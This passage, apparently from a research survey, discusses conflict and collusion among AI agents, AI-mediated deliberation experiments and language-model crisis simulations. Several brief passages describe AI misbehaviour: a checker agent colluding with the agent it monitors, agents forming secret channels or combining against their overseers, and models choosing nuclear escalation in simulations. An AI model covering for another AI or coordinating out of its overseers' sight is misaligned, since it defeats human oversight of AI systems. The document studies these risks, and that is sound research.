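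The second instruction is essential because an agent that knew a breakdown was harmless might bargain more aggressively and cause more breakdowns. Each principal also has to trust that the other gave the agreed instructions and will accept the result of the draw. If they had that much trust, they might have avoided the dispute altogether. Still, they only need to trust each other to follow the procedure, and do not have to agree beforehand on who deserves what.

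### Whether capability alone brings cooperation

Researchers would have less reason to develop these remedies if capable agents would work them out for themselves. Hammond and colleagues see some grounds for optimism, because AI systems could avoid errors of judgement that make human conflicts worse by taking in large amounts of information, considering many outcomes and estimating their own uncertainty accurately. Hendrycks and his co-author add that agents able to plan far ahead may have more incentive to cooperate, which fits the mathematics of repeated games.

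Agents built on the same model might also cooperate because they expect each other to think alike. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma believes there is a probability r that its opponent will make the same choice. It can expect 3r points if it cooperates and r + 5(1 − r) if it defects, so cooperation looks better when r is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Some decision theorists accept this reasoning. Others object that an agent's choice does not cause its opponent's, so defecting still earns more whatever the opponent does. An agent might follow either view, depending on its training.

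Hammond and colleagues argue that bargaining fails because of strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not solve the problem. They compare advanced agents to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves. Hendrycks and his co-author point out that powerful people often prefer domination to cooperation, and that humans found cooperative habits hard to establish and enforce.

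Hammond and colleagues have the better argument about private information. A calculated correctly when it made its low offer, and a more capable A with the same information would have made the same offer. It could do better only by discovering B's cost, which a more capable B would be better at hiding. Commitment problems are different, because capable agents might build the means to make reliable promises. Christiano made a similar point in his reply to Critch.

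But agents might have to reach an agreement before those means exist. They could also enter a crisis with bad habits from training. Hammond and colleagues mention vengefulness and a tendency to see every situation as pure conflict, both of which models might learn from human writing. They also warn that an agent trained against too narrow a range of negotiators could become badly overconfident when the stakes are high. So even if cooperation eventually improves with capability, researchers could usefully work on things that are hard to change later: what training teaches agents about conflict, which commitments people allow them to make, and whether rival developers share a way of verifying claims.

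### The research that each argument supports

The argument from human conflict supports building tools for people, such as software for mediation, forecasting and checking compliance with arms agreements. Researchers would have to test these tools with people who have real disputes and something to lose. This work would be worth doing even if nobody gave AI agents much independence, and it does not require agents to cooperate with one another.

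To reduce conflict between AI systems, researchers would need to study bargaining among agents built by different developers for principals with different interests. Agents that train together may learn to cooperate with each other but remain unable to cooperate with unfamiliar agents. Researchers would also need to study the remedies described above and how they could be misused to make threats.

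Under the restraint argument, agents need to be able to detect a power-seeking system, agree on a response and act without waiting for others to go first. The argument also supports measures outside cooperation research, such as spreading computing power widely and using different kinds of models so that they don't all fail together.

These programmes can interfere with each other. An agent trained always to settle will tend to give in to a power-seeking system, but an agent willing to fight such a system may also be more willing to fight a legitimate rival. As a partial answer, Hammond and colleagues suggest calibrating punishments to deter defection without causing unnecessary damage. Restraining a power-seeking system may also require other AI systems to join forces faster than people can follow, and systems with that skill could use it against their overseers.

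The arguments also support different distributions of power. If one system dominated all the others, agents would have little reason to fight each other, but nothing could restrain that system if it went wrong. If power were divided among many systems, they could restrain one another, though more of them would be strong enough to start a ruinous fight.

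## A classification of failures among AI agents: miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Conflict and collusion between AI agents can both do harm, but they need different remedies, and a remedy for one may worsen the other. In their 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues classify failures by what people want from the agents and by the agents' own objectives.

### Two questions and three failures

The first question is whether people want the agents to cooperate, as in a team, or to compete, as in a market. The second is whether the agents' goals are identical, overlapping or completely opposed. Together they give six combinations:

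| | Identical goals | Overlapping goals | Opposed goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People want cooperation | Miscoordination | Conflict | Left out |
| People want competition | Collusion | Collusion | Collusion |

Hammond and colleagues leave out the case where people want cooperation but the agents' goals are completely opposed. In pure conflict, every outcome lies on the Pareto frontier, so no change would benefit both agents. People might still want the conflict to stop because it harms bystanders, but the classification has no category for this case. Opposed goals also leave little room for collusion. Two chess players who care only about winning cannot both gain by fixing a game, although two poker players can collude against a third.

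Miscoordination occurs when agents in a common-interest setting, where they all succeed or fail together, choose incompatible actions. Two agents competing for a prize only one can win are not in such a setting, even though they want the same thing. Human teammates rarely share a goal completely, since each may hope to score the winning point. Completely shared goals are more likely among AI agents, because a company can give several of them exactly the same goal.

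Conflict covers any outcome of a mixed-motive setting that falls short of the Pareto frontier, including many that involve no violence. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and cancel all but one once its user has decided. If every diner's assistant did this, restaurants would appear fully booked but end up half empty, and nearly everyone would be worse off than if each assistant had booked one table.

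Collusion has no agreed definition, but it usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense. The standard example is companies working together to keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues broaden the term in two ways to fit AI. Pricing programs may learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages or having intentions. Agents that fully share a goal may also collude, if people do not want them to pursue it together.

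### The driving experiment

Incompatible conventions are one of the simplest causes of miscoordination. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but each is safe only if everyone else does the same. Agents that need to match each other therefore lack a guarantee that exists in two-player games of pure conflict, where an agent can learn an equilibrium strategy that secures a minimum result whatever its opponent does.

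Hammond and colleagues tested this with language models acting as drivers. They gave one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, extra training on American traffic rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle pass. They trained another copy on Indian rules, under which drivers move left. In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. Another model, GPT-4 Vision, described the scene in words, and each driver chose a move, such as changing lane or keeping its speed. The researchers counted a failure whenever the moves clashed and blocked the ambulance.

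Models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40 simulations (5 per cent), while the American and Indian models failed in 31 of 40 (77.5 per cent). These samples are small, but if the simulations were independent, a standard calculation puts the underlying rates at roughly 1 to 17 per cent and 62 to 88 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The design nearly guarantees this result, because the researchers taught the models contradictory rules and then put them on the same road. The result is weak evidence of how often real cars would fail. A real car would normally follow the rules of the country it was in, and it could adjust when it saw another car start to move. Hammond and colleagues warn that the experiment may not reflect driving with complex sensors and continuous control. They report no simulations with two models trained on the same country's rules, which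 would have shown whether the extra training had made the models worse drivers in general.

The experiment does show that two agents can fail together even when each works well on its own. Each model had learned a rule that works in its own country, so a developer who tested it among drivers following the same rule might have found nothing wrong. Developers mostly test their systems separately, so their safety tests can miss this kind of failure.

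### What greater capability would change

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. If agents share a goal and can talk, one can announce a plan for the rest to follow, and none of them has a reason to lie about the plan or depart from it. The exceptions are when communicating takes too much time or other resources, as when two cars have a split second to avoid a crash, or when the agents do not realise they need to coordinate.

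They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want. A more capable agent is better at pursuing its goals, so it may make that outcome less likely. In the restaurant example, people could always have booked every table in town, but it would have taken all afternoon and been embarrassing, and a capable assistant removes both obstacles.

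This forecast is based on reasoning about incentives, not a measured trend. It is more convincing for collusion than for conflict, because better communication and planning directly help agents deceive an overseer, whereas capable agents might also overcome the commitment problems that contribute to conflict.

If the forecast is right, current failures are a poor guide to future ones. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations that run several agents, attributes most of the risk such organisations then faced to agents that were not capable enough. Progress should ease most of these problems. An organisation that saw its agents fail less often each year could therefore conclude that they were becoming safer, even as the chance of collusion rose.

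### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues separate the three failures from seven mechanisms that can contribute to them, which they call risk factors:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not, as when the seller of a used car knows about its faults.
- Network effects: the pattern of connections among agents can turn a small local fault into a widespread one.
- Selection pressures: training methods and customers' choices favour some traits over others, so developers who reward agents for beating rivals may end up with spiteful agents.
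- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adjusting to one another can enter a feedback loop, as when each trading program's sale prompts the next program to sell.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss out on joint gains, but the means to make promises can also serve to make threats.
- Emergent agency: a group can have abilities or goals that none of its members has, much as a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could.
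- Multi-agent security: attackers can use many agents at once, or plant instructions that one agent passes to the next.

Emergent agency is the most speculative of the seven factors. Hammond and colleagues knew of no example among advanced AI agents, and it is the only factor they give no dedicated case study.

Unequal information can lead to miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Suppose two robots from one salvage company are exploring a wrecked ship. If one finds a blocked passage but cannot warn the other in time, and the other swims into it, they have miscoordinated. Conflict can arise if the robots instead belong to rival companies that are negotiating how to share the job. Each company may overstate its costs, and the talks may collapse even though both would have profited from a deal. If both companies' agents know what the cargo is worth and its owner does not, they can collude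 by agreeing to bid low for it. A better radio would prevent only the miscoordination.

Several factors can also contribute to one failure in sequence. For example, private information may start a dispute, feedback may then escalate it, and a lack of trust may stop the parties from ending it.

### Three cases that strain the scheme

The first question can have more than one answer, depending on who counts as part of the group. Suppose the pricing agents of two shops undercut each other until neither shop makes a profit. Between the two shops this is a conflict, because both would do better with higher prices. But their customers benefit from the low prices, and if the agents stopped undercutting each other, a competition authority might call it collusion. If the group includes the customers, the shops may be unable to gain except at the customers' expense, which would put the low prices on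 the Pareto frontier. Someone therefore has to decide whose interests count before applying the scheme. The customers may also end up worse off if one shop goes bankrupt and the other raises its prices.

In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon responded to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. Hammond and colleagues cite the incident in their discussion of collusion and again as an example of a feedback loop. It fits better as a feedback loop, since no seller profits from a price that nobody will pay.

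Agents that shield one another from correction are harder to classify. Suppose a company has one agent write software and another check it, and the checker passes work that it should reject. The case is hard to classify because the company wants the two agents to cooperate on the project but also wants the checker to act as an adversary. If the checker is covering for the writer, this is collusion, which is serious here because many plans for controlling advanced AI rely on one system to oversee another. Hammond and colleagues note that hardly anyone had investigated how well such plans withstand collusion.

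But the checker may simply share the writer's blind spot. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) point out that supervising models can inherit the biases of the agents they monitor because they have the same underlying design. To the company, a shared blind spot looks just like a cover-up, because the faulty software passes either way. Stopping the agents from communicating might prevent a cover-up but wouldn't fix a shared blind spot, which calls for a different kind of checker.

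A cascade of errors with no strategic motive falls outside the three failures. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as one for teenagers, and answered the same questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. No agent had anything to gain from the errors, and small losses in each rewrite were enough to produce a large total loss.

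Hammond and colleagues treat failures like this one under the risk factors rather than as miscoordination, and say that some dangers come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability and not from their goals. If sharing a task and falling short of the best result counted as miscoordination, any incompetent team would be miscoordinating, and the word would explain nothing. The failures left outside the classification are a large exception. Of the 13 case studies in the report, Hammond and colleagues assign five, including the news experiment and the 2010 Flash Crash on the American stock market, to none of the three failures.

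### Rival classifications

Later classifications cover much of this gap, mostly by sorting failures on something other than incentives. Bisconti and colleagues sort them by the size of the group:

- Micro-level risks arise between about two and five agents, as when the agents gradually come to mean different things by the same word.
- Meso-level risks arise among dozens or hundreds, as when similar models settle too early on the same wrong answer and take their agreement as proof.
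- Macro-level risks affect a whole system, as when models train on each other's output and the text they produce becomes more uniform and less accurate.

The scheme draws attention to how a fault grows. For example, Bisconti and colleagues suggest measuring how long an error takes to reach half the agents in a network. They argue that beyond a certain point, correcting individual agents no longer restores order, even if every agent is aligned. They had not tested this claim when they proposed it, and they call the classification conceptual and preliminary.

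Some failures are hard to classify by scale, however. Bisconti and colleagues put collusion at the macro level, although it needs only two agents, and they put secret channels forming between agents at the micro level. They also describe "miscoordination" as something like a tragedy of the commons, which is a social dilemma, so Hammond and colleagues would call it conflict. The difference matters because agents that share a goal have a reason to follow a rule that helps them coordinate, while agents in a tragedy of the commons each have a reason to break it.

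Reid and colleagues consider only agents that a single organisation controls, such as a personnel agent that arranges a new employee's pay and computer access with agents in other departments. Their six failure modes are cascading errors, garbled communication, the shared weaknesses of similar models, a tendency to conform, wrong assumptions about what other agents know, and mixed motives. Even agents with one owner can have mixed motives and work against each other, for instance if each department's agent pursues its own target. The list does not include collusion. Reid and colleagues also do not try to judge how severe the failures would be, because that depends on where an organisation uses its agents. Their guide is therefore more helpful to a manager than to someone estimating catastrophic risk.

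A scheme called MAST classifies failures using records of what agents did. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that MAST's creators annotated more than 1,600 records from seven systems and found 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into faulty design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking or stopping of tasks. This gives MAST a firmer empirical basis than a scheme derived from theory, but records of existing systems cannot include failures that have not yet happened, such as a war between AI agents.

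Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also describe a 2026 classification by Idowu and co-authors, which sorts remedies for collusion rather than types of failure. The remedies come from human institutions and include penalties, leniency for whistleblowers, audits and changes to market rules. Idowu and co-authors say that distinguishing harmful collusion from useful cooperation is one of the open difficulties, and the price war raises the same problem.

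*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 sets of safety tests using ten categories of risk, and puts collusion, cascading failures, leaked information and miscoordination into a single category. This is reasonable for a broad survey, but a test of whether agents can divide up a task then counts towards the same category as a test of whether they would deceive an auditor. Good results on the first test are not evidence that agents would do well on the second, and may even suggest that they would do badly.

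Classifying failures by the agents' incentives is the most useful starting point for studying catastrophic risk because it distinguishes agents that would accept correction from agents with a reason to resist it. This classification needs a fourth category for failures without a motive, and Bisconti, Reid and their colleagues describe most of the failures that belong in it.

### Remedies that trade one failure for another

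People want agents to cooperate in one row of the table and compete in the other, so making agents better at working together can help in the first case and do harm in the second. For example, a fast private channel would let two cars agree on which way to swerve, but it would also let two bidders agree on a price. Some researchers propose preventing collusion by restricting what agents can tell each other, but that would bring back the split-second failures the channel was meant to avoid.

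The same is true of commitment. A device that lets two rival states keep a promise to disarm would also let two shops keep a promise not to cut prices. Monitoring can build trust between strangers by showing who has behaved well, but a cartel could use the same records to find out which members had cheated.

Variety among models has the opposite effect. Hammond and colleagues recommend it to protect against many agents failing together, and it should also make the writer and checker less likely to share a blind spot. But the driving experiment suggests that variety can lead to miscoordination, since the two models given different training blocked the ambulance far more often than the two without that training. Common conventions would reduce this problem if developers agreed on them before their agents interacted.

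Researchers who find a way to make agents cooperate more should therefore also test it where cooperation is unwelcome, for example by having the same agents bid against each other in an auction or audit each other's work.

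## Experiments in which AI helps people find agreement

The argument that AI could prevent wars between people depends on software being able to help hostile parties settle. Researchers have tested AI mediators with thousands of people, but most were members of the public who disagreed about policy or role-played a made-up dispute. Participants often preferred the AI's wording to that of untrained human mediators, and some groups ended up less divided. None of the experiments has shown that an AI mediator makes talks less likely to break down.

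### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known experiment tested the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports trials with 5,734 people in the UK. The machine grew out of an earlier system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). Participants preferred the earlier system's statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65 per cent of the time.

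Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure. A group of up to five people spends about 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads the paragraphs and drafts a number of possible group statements.
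3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the most promising drafts. The participants then rank these themselves, and the same kind of rule picks a winner.
5. The participants write criticisms of the winning statement.
6. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the participants rank those too. Finally, each person chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

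The third and fourth steps include a simulated election, in which the software votes on each person's behalf. Suppose Ann wants to lower the voting age, Ben wants to keep it at 18, and Cara is undecided. The first model drafts three statements. Statement X would lower the age for all elections, Y would lower it for local elections only, and Z would keep it at 18 but add lessons about politics at school. The second model predicts these rankings:

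| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | X | Z | Y |
| Second choice | Y | Y | Z |
| Third choice | Z | X | X |

Each statement is one person's first choice, so counting first choices would produce a tie. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Ben and Cara prefer Y to X, and Ann and Cara prefer Y to Z. Y therefore beats each rival by two votes to one and wins, although only Cara ranks it first.

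A single wrong prediction can change the result. If the second model had predicted that Ann would put Z above Y, Z would have beaten both rivals by two to one, and the system would have favoured the statement Ann likes least. The quality of the predictions also matters a great deal in practice. When Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements. The second model, which they had trained on real participants' rankings, predicted people's choices better than a much larger general-purpose model without that training.

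The system can also suggest something that nobody in the group has proposed. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a session in which five people considered whether voting should be compulsory. The first winning statement leaned against compulsion and recommended that the government find other ways to raise turnout, which none of the five had mentioned. By the end, four agreed that the government should not fine people for failing to vote. The fifth still disagreed and had stopped writing comments.

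### How it compared with human mediators

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators in 56 per cent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. This is a modest advantage, since two equally good mediators would each win half the time. According to the LessWrong explainer, the human mediators were untrained people from the same pool as the participants, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional mediators. The AI and the human mediators were about equally good at increasing agreement within a group. The AI's clearest advantage was speed, as it wrote a statement in seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

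Groups with an AI mediator became less divided, while people who only read each other's opinions did not. Exposure to other views therefore probably does not explain the whole effect. But participants reported their new positions at the end of the same session, so the result does not show whether the change lasted.

The evidence on how the AI treated minority views depends on the measure. Participants thought the AI presented the majority's position better than human mediators did, but their ratings of how well each covered the minority's position did not differ significantly. Tessler and colleagues also used numerical representations of the texts' meaning to estimate how much each opinion influenced the group statement. In the first round, the majority and minority had influence roughly in proportion to their size. After the criticisms, the minority had more than its share, perhaps because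 people who dislike a statement have more to say about it. A minority might welcome this, but it means the system did not treat every opinion equally.

The researchers repeated the experiment in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to match the UK population, and again found that groups converged. On some questions, different groups also shifted in the same direction.

All these trials avoided some of the most hostile disagreements. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, notes that a language model generated candidate questions from a small set of examples, and the designers removed any questions likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments. This was a reasonable way to protect participants, but it excluded the arguments that would test a mediator most. The trials also could not measure how many people would refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent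 Revolution* (2026) reports another study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was facilitating it, especially if they already distrusted AI.

### AI mediators in disputes between two people

Disputes differ from policy discussions in that at least one side thinks the other has wronged it. For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes, about matters such as barking dogs and undelivered parcels, and compared how people and OpenAI's GPT-4o would intervene. Evaluators who did not know which was which preferred the model's choice of approach in 22 cases and the human's in 19, with nine ties. They therefore judged the model's choice to be as good or better in 62 per cent of cases, and the human's in 56 per cent.

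The model did much better at writing the message itself. Evaluators preferred its message to the human-written one in 60 per cent of cases and rated it at least as good in 84 per cent. But none of the human writers or evaluators had experience as a mediator, and no one was there to respond to the messages. The study measured whether the messages read well, which may be only loosely related to whether they would have settled a dispute.

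Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested AI mediators in live disputes. Each of 164 people played an online seller in a quarrel with a buyer, whom GPT-4o played. The buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believed that the wrong one had arrived and wanted a refund. Each side had also posted a bad review of the other. They could bargain over the refund, the two reviews and apologies, and either could walk away. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human one and the rest had none:

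| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Human | 50 | 58% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. A standard calculation comparing the AI mediator with no mediator puts the true effect between 25 percentage points fewer failures and 11 points more, so the AI may have helped a great deal or made matters slightly worse.

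The failures were wasteful, because a seller got no bonus if either side walked away. Before the dispute, each seller had divided 100 points among the four issues to show how much each mattered. On these scores, a half refund with both reviews withdrawn would have been worth about 50 points to the average seller and 44.5 to the buyer, while no deal was worth nothing. Both sides usually had something to gain from settling, but about half of the disputes ended without a deal.

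The AI mediator did have some effect on the conversation. Another language model scored negative emotion in the seller's messages from 0 to 1, and the average fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator spoke to 0.18 afterwards. It did not fall significantly with a human mediator or with none. But the model's scores for fear hardly matched those of human raters, and its scores for anger matched only moderately. The AI mediator also suggested a trade between issues at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. Where the two sides' priorities left more room for trades, pairs with an AI mediator seemed to score more points combined than pairs with a human one, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

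Two features of the design limit what the results imply about real conflicts. The AI buyer seems to have been much harder to settle with than a person, since only about one in five disputes in an earlier collection based on the same story ended without a deal. Hale and Gratch also gave every mediator both sides' scores, which removed the problem of private information.

### Rewording messages and guiding group decisions

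An AI can also help people talk without proposing an agreement. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which one person in a divisive online conversation about politics received suggestions for rewording messages, and could accept, change or ignore them. The other person then rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy. The result is useful for a society that has to live with disagreement, but more polite conversation may not resolve a dispute between two governments that want the same territory.

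Evidence from group decisions is less encouraging. In the trial reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay 2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for an imaginary sporting event. Each member had only some of the relevant facts, and a group could identify the best city only by combining them. A GPT-4o facilitator got people to share more of what they knew, mainly by drawing out the quietest members, but neither AI nor human facilitators significantly improved the final choice. Drawing out information was not enough even though the members had a common interest and no reason to hide anything from each other, so it is unlikely to be enough between rivals who benefit from secrecy.

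Facilitation also made little difference to how people felt in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), in which groups of three divided money among charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 both without a facilitator and with each of two styles of AI facilitation. The groups were already content without help, so the AI had little room to improve their satisfaction. A mediator probably helps most where people are struggling to agree, and experiments with cooperative strangers may underestimate its value there.

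### Polis, Community Notes and agreement across camps

Other tools search for agreement that already exists. On Polis, an online consultation platform, people post short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements the groups agree or disagree on. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users add context to misleading posts. Roughly speaking, it displays a note only if people on both sides of the political divide rate it helpful.

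*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) explains two ways to rank statements by their appeal across camps. Suppose one camp has 90 members and the other has 10. Everyone in the large camp agrees with statement P and everyone in the small camp rejects it, while 80 per cent of each camp agrees with statement Q. P would win an ordinary vote, with 90 per cent support overall to Q's 80 per cent.

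The simpler method scores each statement by its approval in the camp that likes it least, so a large camp cannot outvote a small one. P gets 0 and Q gets 80, so Q wins.

Community Notes works out the camps from the votes themselves. It looks for numbers that make this formula match the votes as closely as possible:

Predicted vote = μ + i(person) + i(statement) + f(person) × f(statement)

Here μ is people's general tendency to agree with statements, and i(person) is how much more or less a particular person tends to agree than others do. The two f terms place the person and the statement on the main line of division. The remaining term, i(statement), is the statement's appeal regardless of side, and the system ranks statements by it. The example can be worked out by counting agreement as 1 and disagreement as −1, ignoring the first two terms, and placing the large camp at 1 and the small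 one at −1. P then has a slant of 1 and an appeal of 0, because the political division explains every vote. Q has no slant and an appeal of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Such a ranking rewards people for writing things the other side can accept, and it works with far larger groups than the Habermas Machine's groups of five. But it can find only agreement that someone has already put into words. It also offers nothing in return to the side that has to give something up, although most settlements require such an exchange.

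### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Konya and colleagues combined these methods with language models during the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. From April to July 2024, they worked with more than 100 people from civil society peace groups. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues and then a joint one. The separate dialogues gave each community time to build trust in the process, and participants could write in their own language.

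Participants answered questions anonymously and voted on a sample of each other's answers, and software estimated the votes they had not cast. Ranking methods then selected answers likely to appeal to all sides, and a GPT-4 model merged repeated ideas and tidied the wording. Human experts checked the results before participants voted on them. The process produced ten joint statements, five to world leaders and five to people in the region, and at least 84 per cent of participants on every side supported each one.

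This is the strongest evidence that such tools can work across an active armed conflict, but the participants were peacebuilders who were unusually willing to talk. Supporting a statement also did not oblige them to give up land or weapons. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study rather than research, and they had little opportunity for controlled comparison. We can't tell from it whether skilled human facilitators would have done as well, or whether the statements influenced either side's leaders.

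The United Nations has used similar online dialogues in peacebuilding since 2020 and has held more than 60, in countries including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti. The UN diplomat Stephanie Williams used them during ceasefire negotiations in Libya. The software collects and sorts public opinion, and people conduct the negotiations. A negotiator can use the results to learn what the public would accept or to show reluctant leaders that a compromise has support. This may help most when leaders want peace but fear a public backlash. It would not help if the leaders expected to gain from fighting.

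### Bland compromise, manipulation and control

Software that looks for widely approved statements may produce ones too vague to be worth disagreeing with. For example, almost everyone can support "a fair solution that keeps people safe", but a government could not work out from it what to do. Tessler and colleagues reply that the statements in their small groups were informative, but concede that larger groups might get short, bland ones. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, combining these in clusters of ten tables, and then combining the ten results. People could inspect the statements at each stage, which would make errors easier to find. However, the extra stages might make blandness worse, because the software could leave out another disagreement at each one.

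Some critics also doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts an argument by Volpe that aiming for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. A dispute in the study by Tan and colleagues shows a danger of aiming for agreement. One person had posted a picture of another and refused to delete it. The human mediator said the picture had to be deleted because keeping it without consent was illegal. The model proposed posting a different picture that both would find funny, and the evaluator preferred the model's message. That message was more diplomatic, but it treated a possible violation of rights as a difference in taste. A mediator between a strong country and a weak one could do the same on a larger scale.

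Agreement can also rest on a mistake. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine gives participants no information about the subject. Five people who share a false belief could therefore approve a statement based on it. Tessler and colleagues suggest adding an AI that supplies evidence, but recognise that this would give the system more opportunities to steer people.

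The Habermas Machine already has considerable influence because participants never speak to each other directly. Privacy may encourage honesty, but it also lets whoever controls the mediator control what each person learns about the group. Bakker and colleagues sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone, and those people were more likely to dissent from the result. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people notice when a statement ignores them, though a more skilful manipulator would try to win them over.

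Tessler and colleagues found no link between biased statements and changes in people's beliefs. They also suggest showing participants how the software expects them to vote, so they can correct it. These are sensible safeguards against accidental bias, but neither tests a mediator designed to mislead. Palomo Hernández adds that Google has a commercial interest in presenting AI as a harmless aid to democracy. Rival governments would have a more serious worry, since few would entrust their negotiating position to software built by the other side or one of its companies.

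*Habermolt* (2026) presents a system that takes people further out of the process by having AI representatives deliberate on behalf of those who do not have time to read and reply. Consultations could then include many more people, but the representatives may reach an agreement that the people they represent would reject.

### Why a dangerous conflict is harder

A participant who disliked a group statement on voting could close the browser and lose nothing, and the jersey dispute involved at most three dollars. Such low stakes can make people careless, but they also make it easier to concede. A leader who may lose power, or a country that fears invasion, has much stronger reasons to hold out. Participants in the trials also couldn't attack each other if discussions failed, so they didn't have to worry that the other side was using the talks to prepare an attack.

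Participants also had little reason to lie, because exaggerating an opinion might change the group statement only slightly. A state that would bluff to its rival has the same incentive to mislead a mediator who will base a proposal on its answers, and a better-worded proposal does not remove that incentive. An AI mediator might help if both sides could verify that it would keep certain secrets and use them only to check whether a deal was possible, but none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

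Finally, the statements required no enforcement. A group can agree that the voting age should be lowered without anyone having to lower it. In a conflict over disarmament, agreeing on the text may be the easy part, because commitment problems remain even after every side accepts it. The Habermas Machine trials did not measure whether AI mediation helps with those problems.

The experiments are more relevant to misunderstanding and mistrust. A tool that shows two populations that they want more of the same things than they thought might reduce the pressure on their leaders. But Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private, written deliberation may do little to build trust or empathy, and that resolving conflict may require these more than an agreed text.

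### What a more relevant trial would measure

The main outcome should be how often the parties fail to settle when a deal would have benefited both. A laboratory trial could measure this by having experienced negotiators divide real money. Each side would know how much it would lose if the talks failed, and would have a reason to understate that loss. The researchers would know both figures, so they could identify the avoidable failures, but the mediator would know only what the parties chose to reveal. Comparing the parties' claims with the true figures would show whether they were more honest with an AI mediator than with a human one.

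The trial should continue after the two sides reach a deal. Researchers could later give one side an advantage and the chance to seize the whole prize, then record how many agreements survive. They should also test a mediator that one side secretly controls, and an honest one that both sides suspect of bias, since a mediator can't help if nobody believes it.

Researchers would need to report the worst outcomes as well as the average, and run enough disputes to see them. Suppose an AI mediator prevents ten breakdowns that would each have done 10 units of harm, but causes one that does 1,000. It would have a better settlement record but would have done far more harm than good. Even ordinary failures require large samples. If AI mediation reduced them from 54 to 47 per cent, a trial would need about 800 disputes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Hale and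 Gratch had between 50 and 59.

Nuclear crises are too rare for field trials, so the trials would have to use serious conflicts that occur often enough to compare, such as strikes or local ceasefire violations. Organisations that already mediate these conflicts could give AI support to a random half of their cases and record how long each settlement lasted, whether violence resumed and whether the weaker side had to accept worse terms.

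## Crisis simulations with language models

In a crisis simulation, language models play governments or advise them, and researchers record whether the models hold back or escalate. The results are relevant to the risks of leaders receiving bad advice and of AI agents fighting on behalf of states. Models have often escalated, but how far they go depends heavily on the rules and wording of the game. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear strike in under 2 per cent of its answers in one 2026 study and in nearly every run of another.

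### Eight nations run by one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. In each simulation, a single model controlled all eight nations. Every day, each nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, from a list ranging from disarmament to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a world with no recent attack, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack.

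They scored each action for severity:

| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear strike | 60 |

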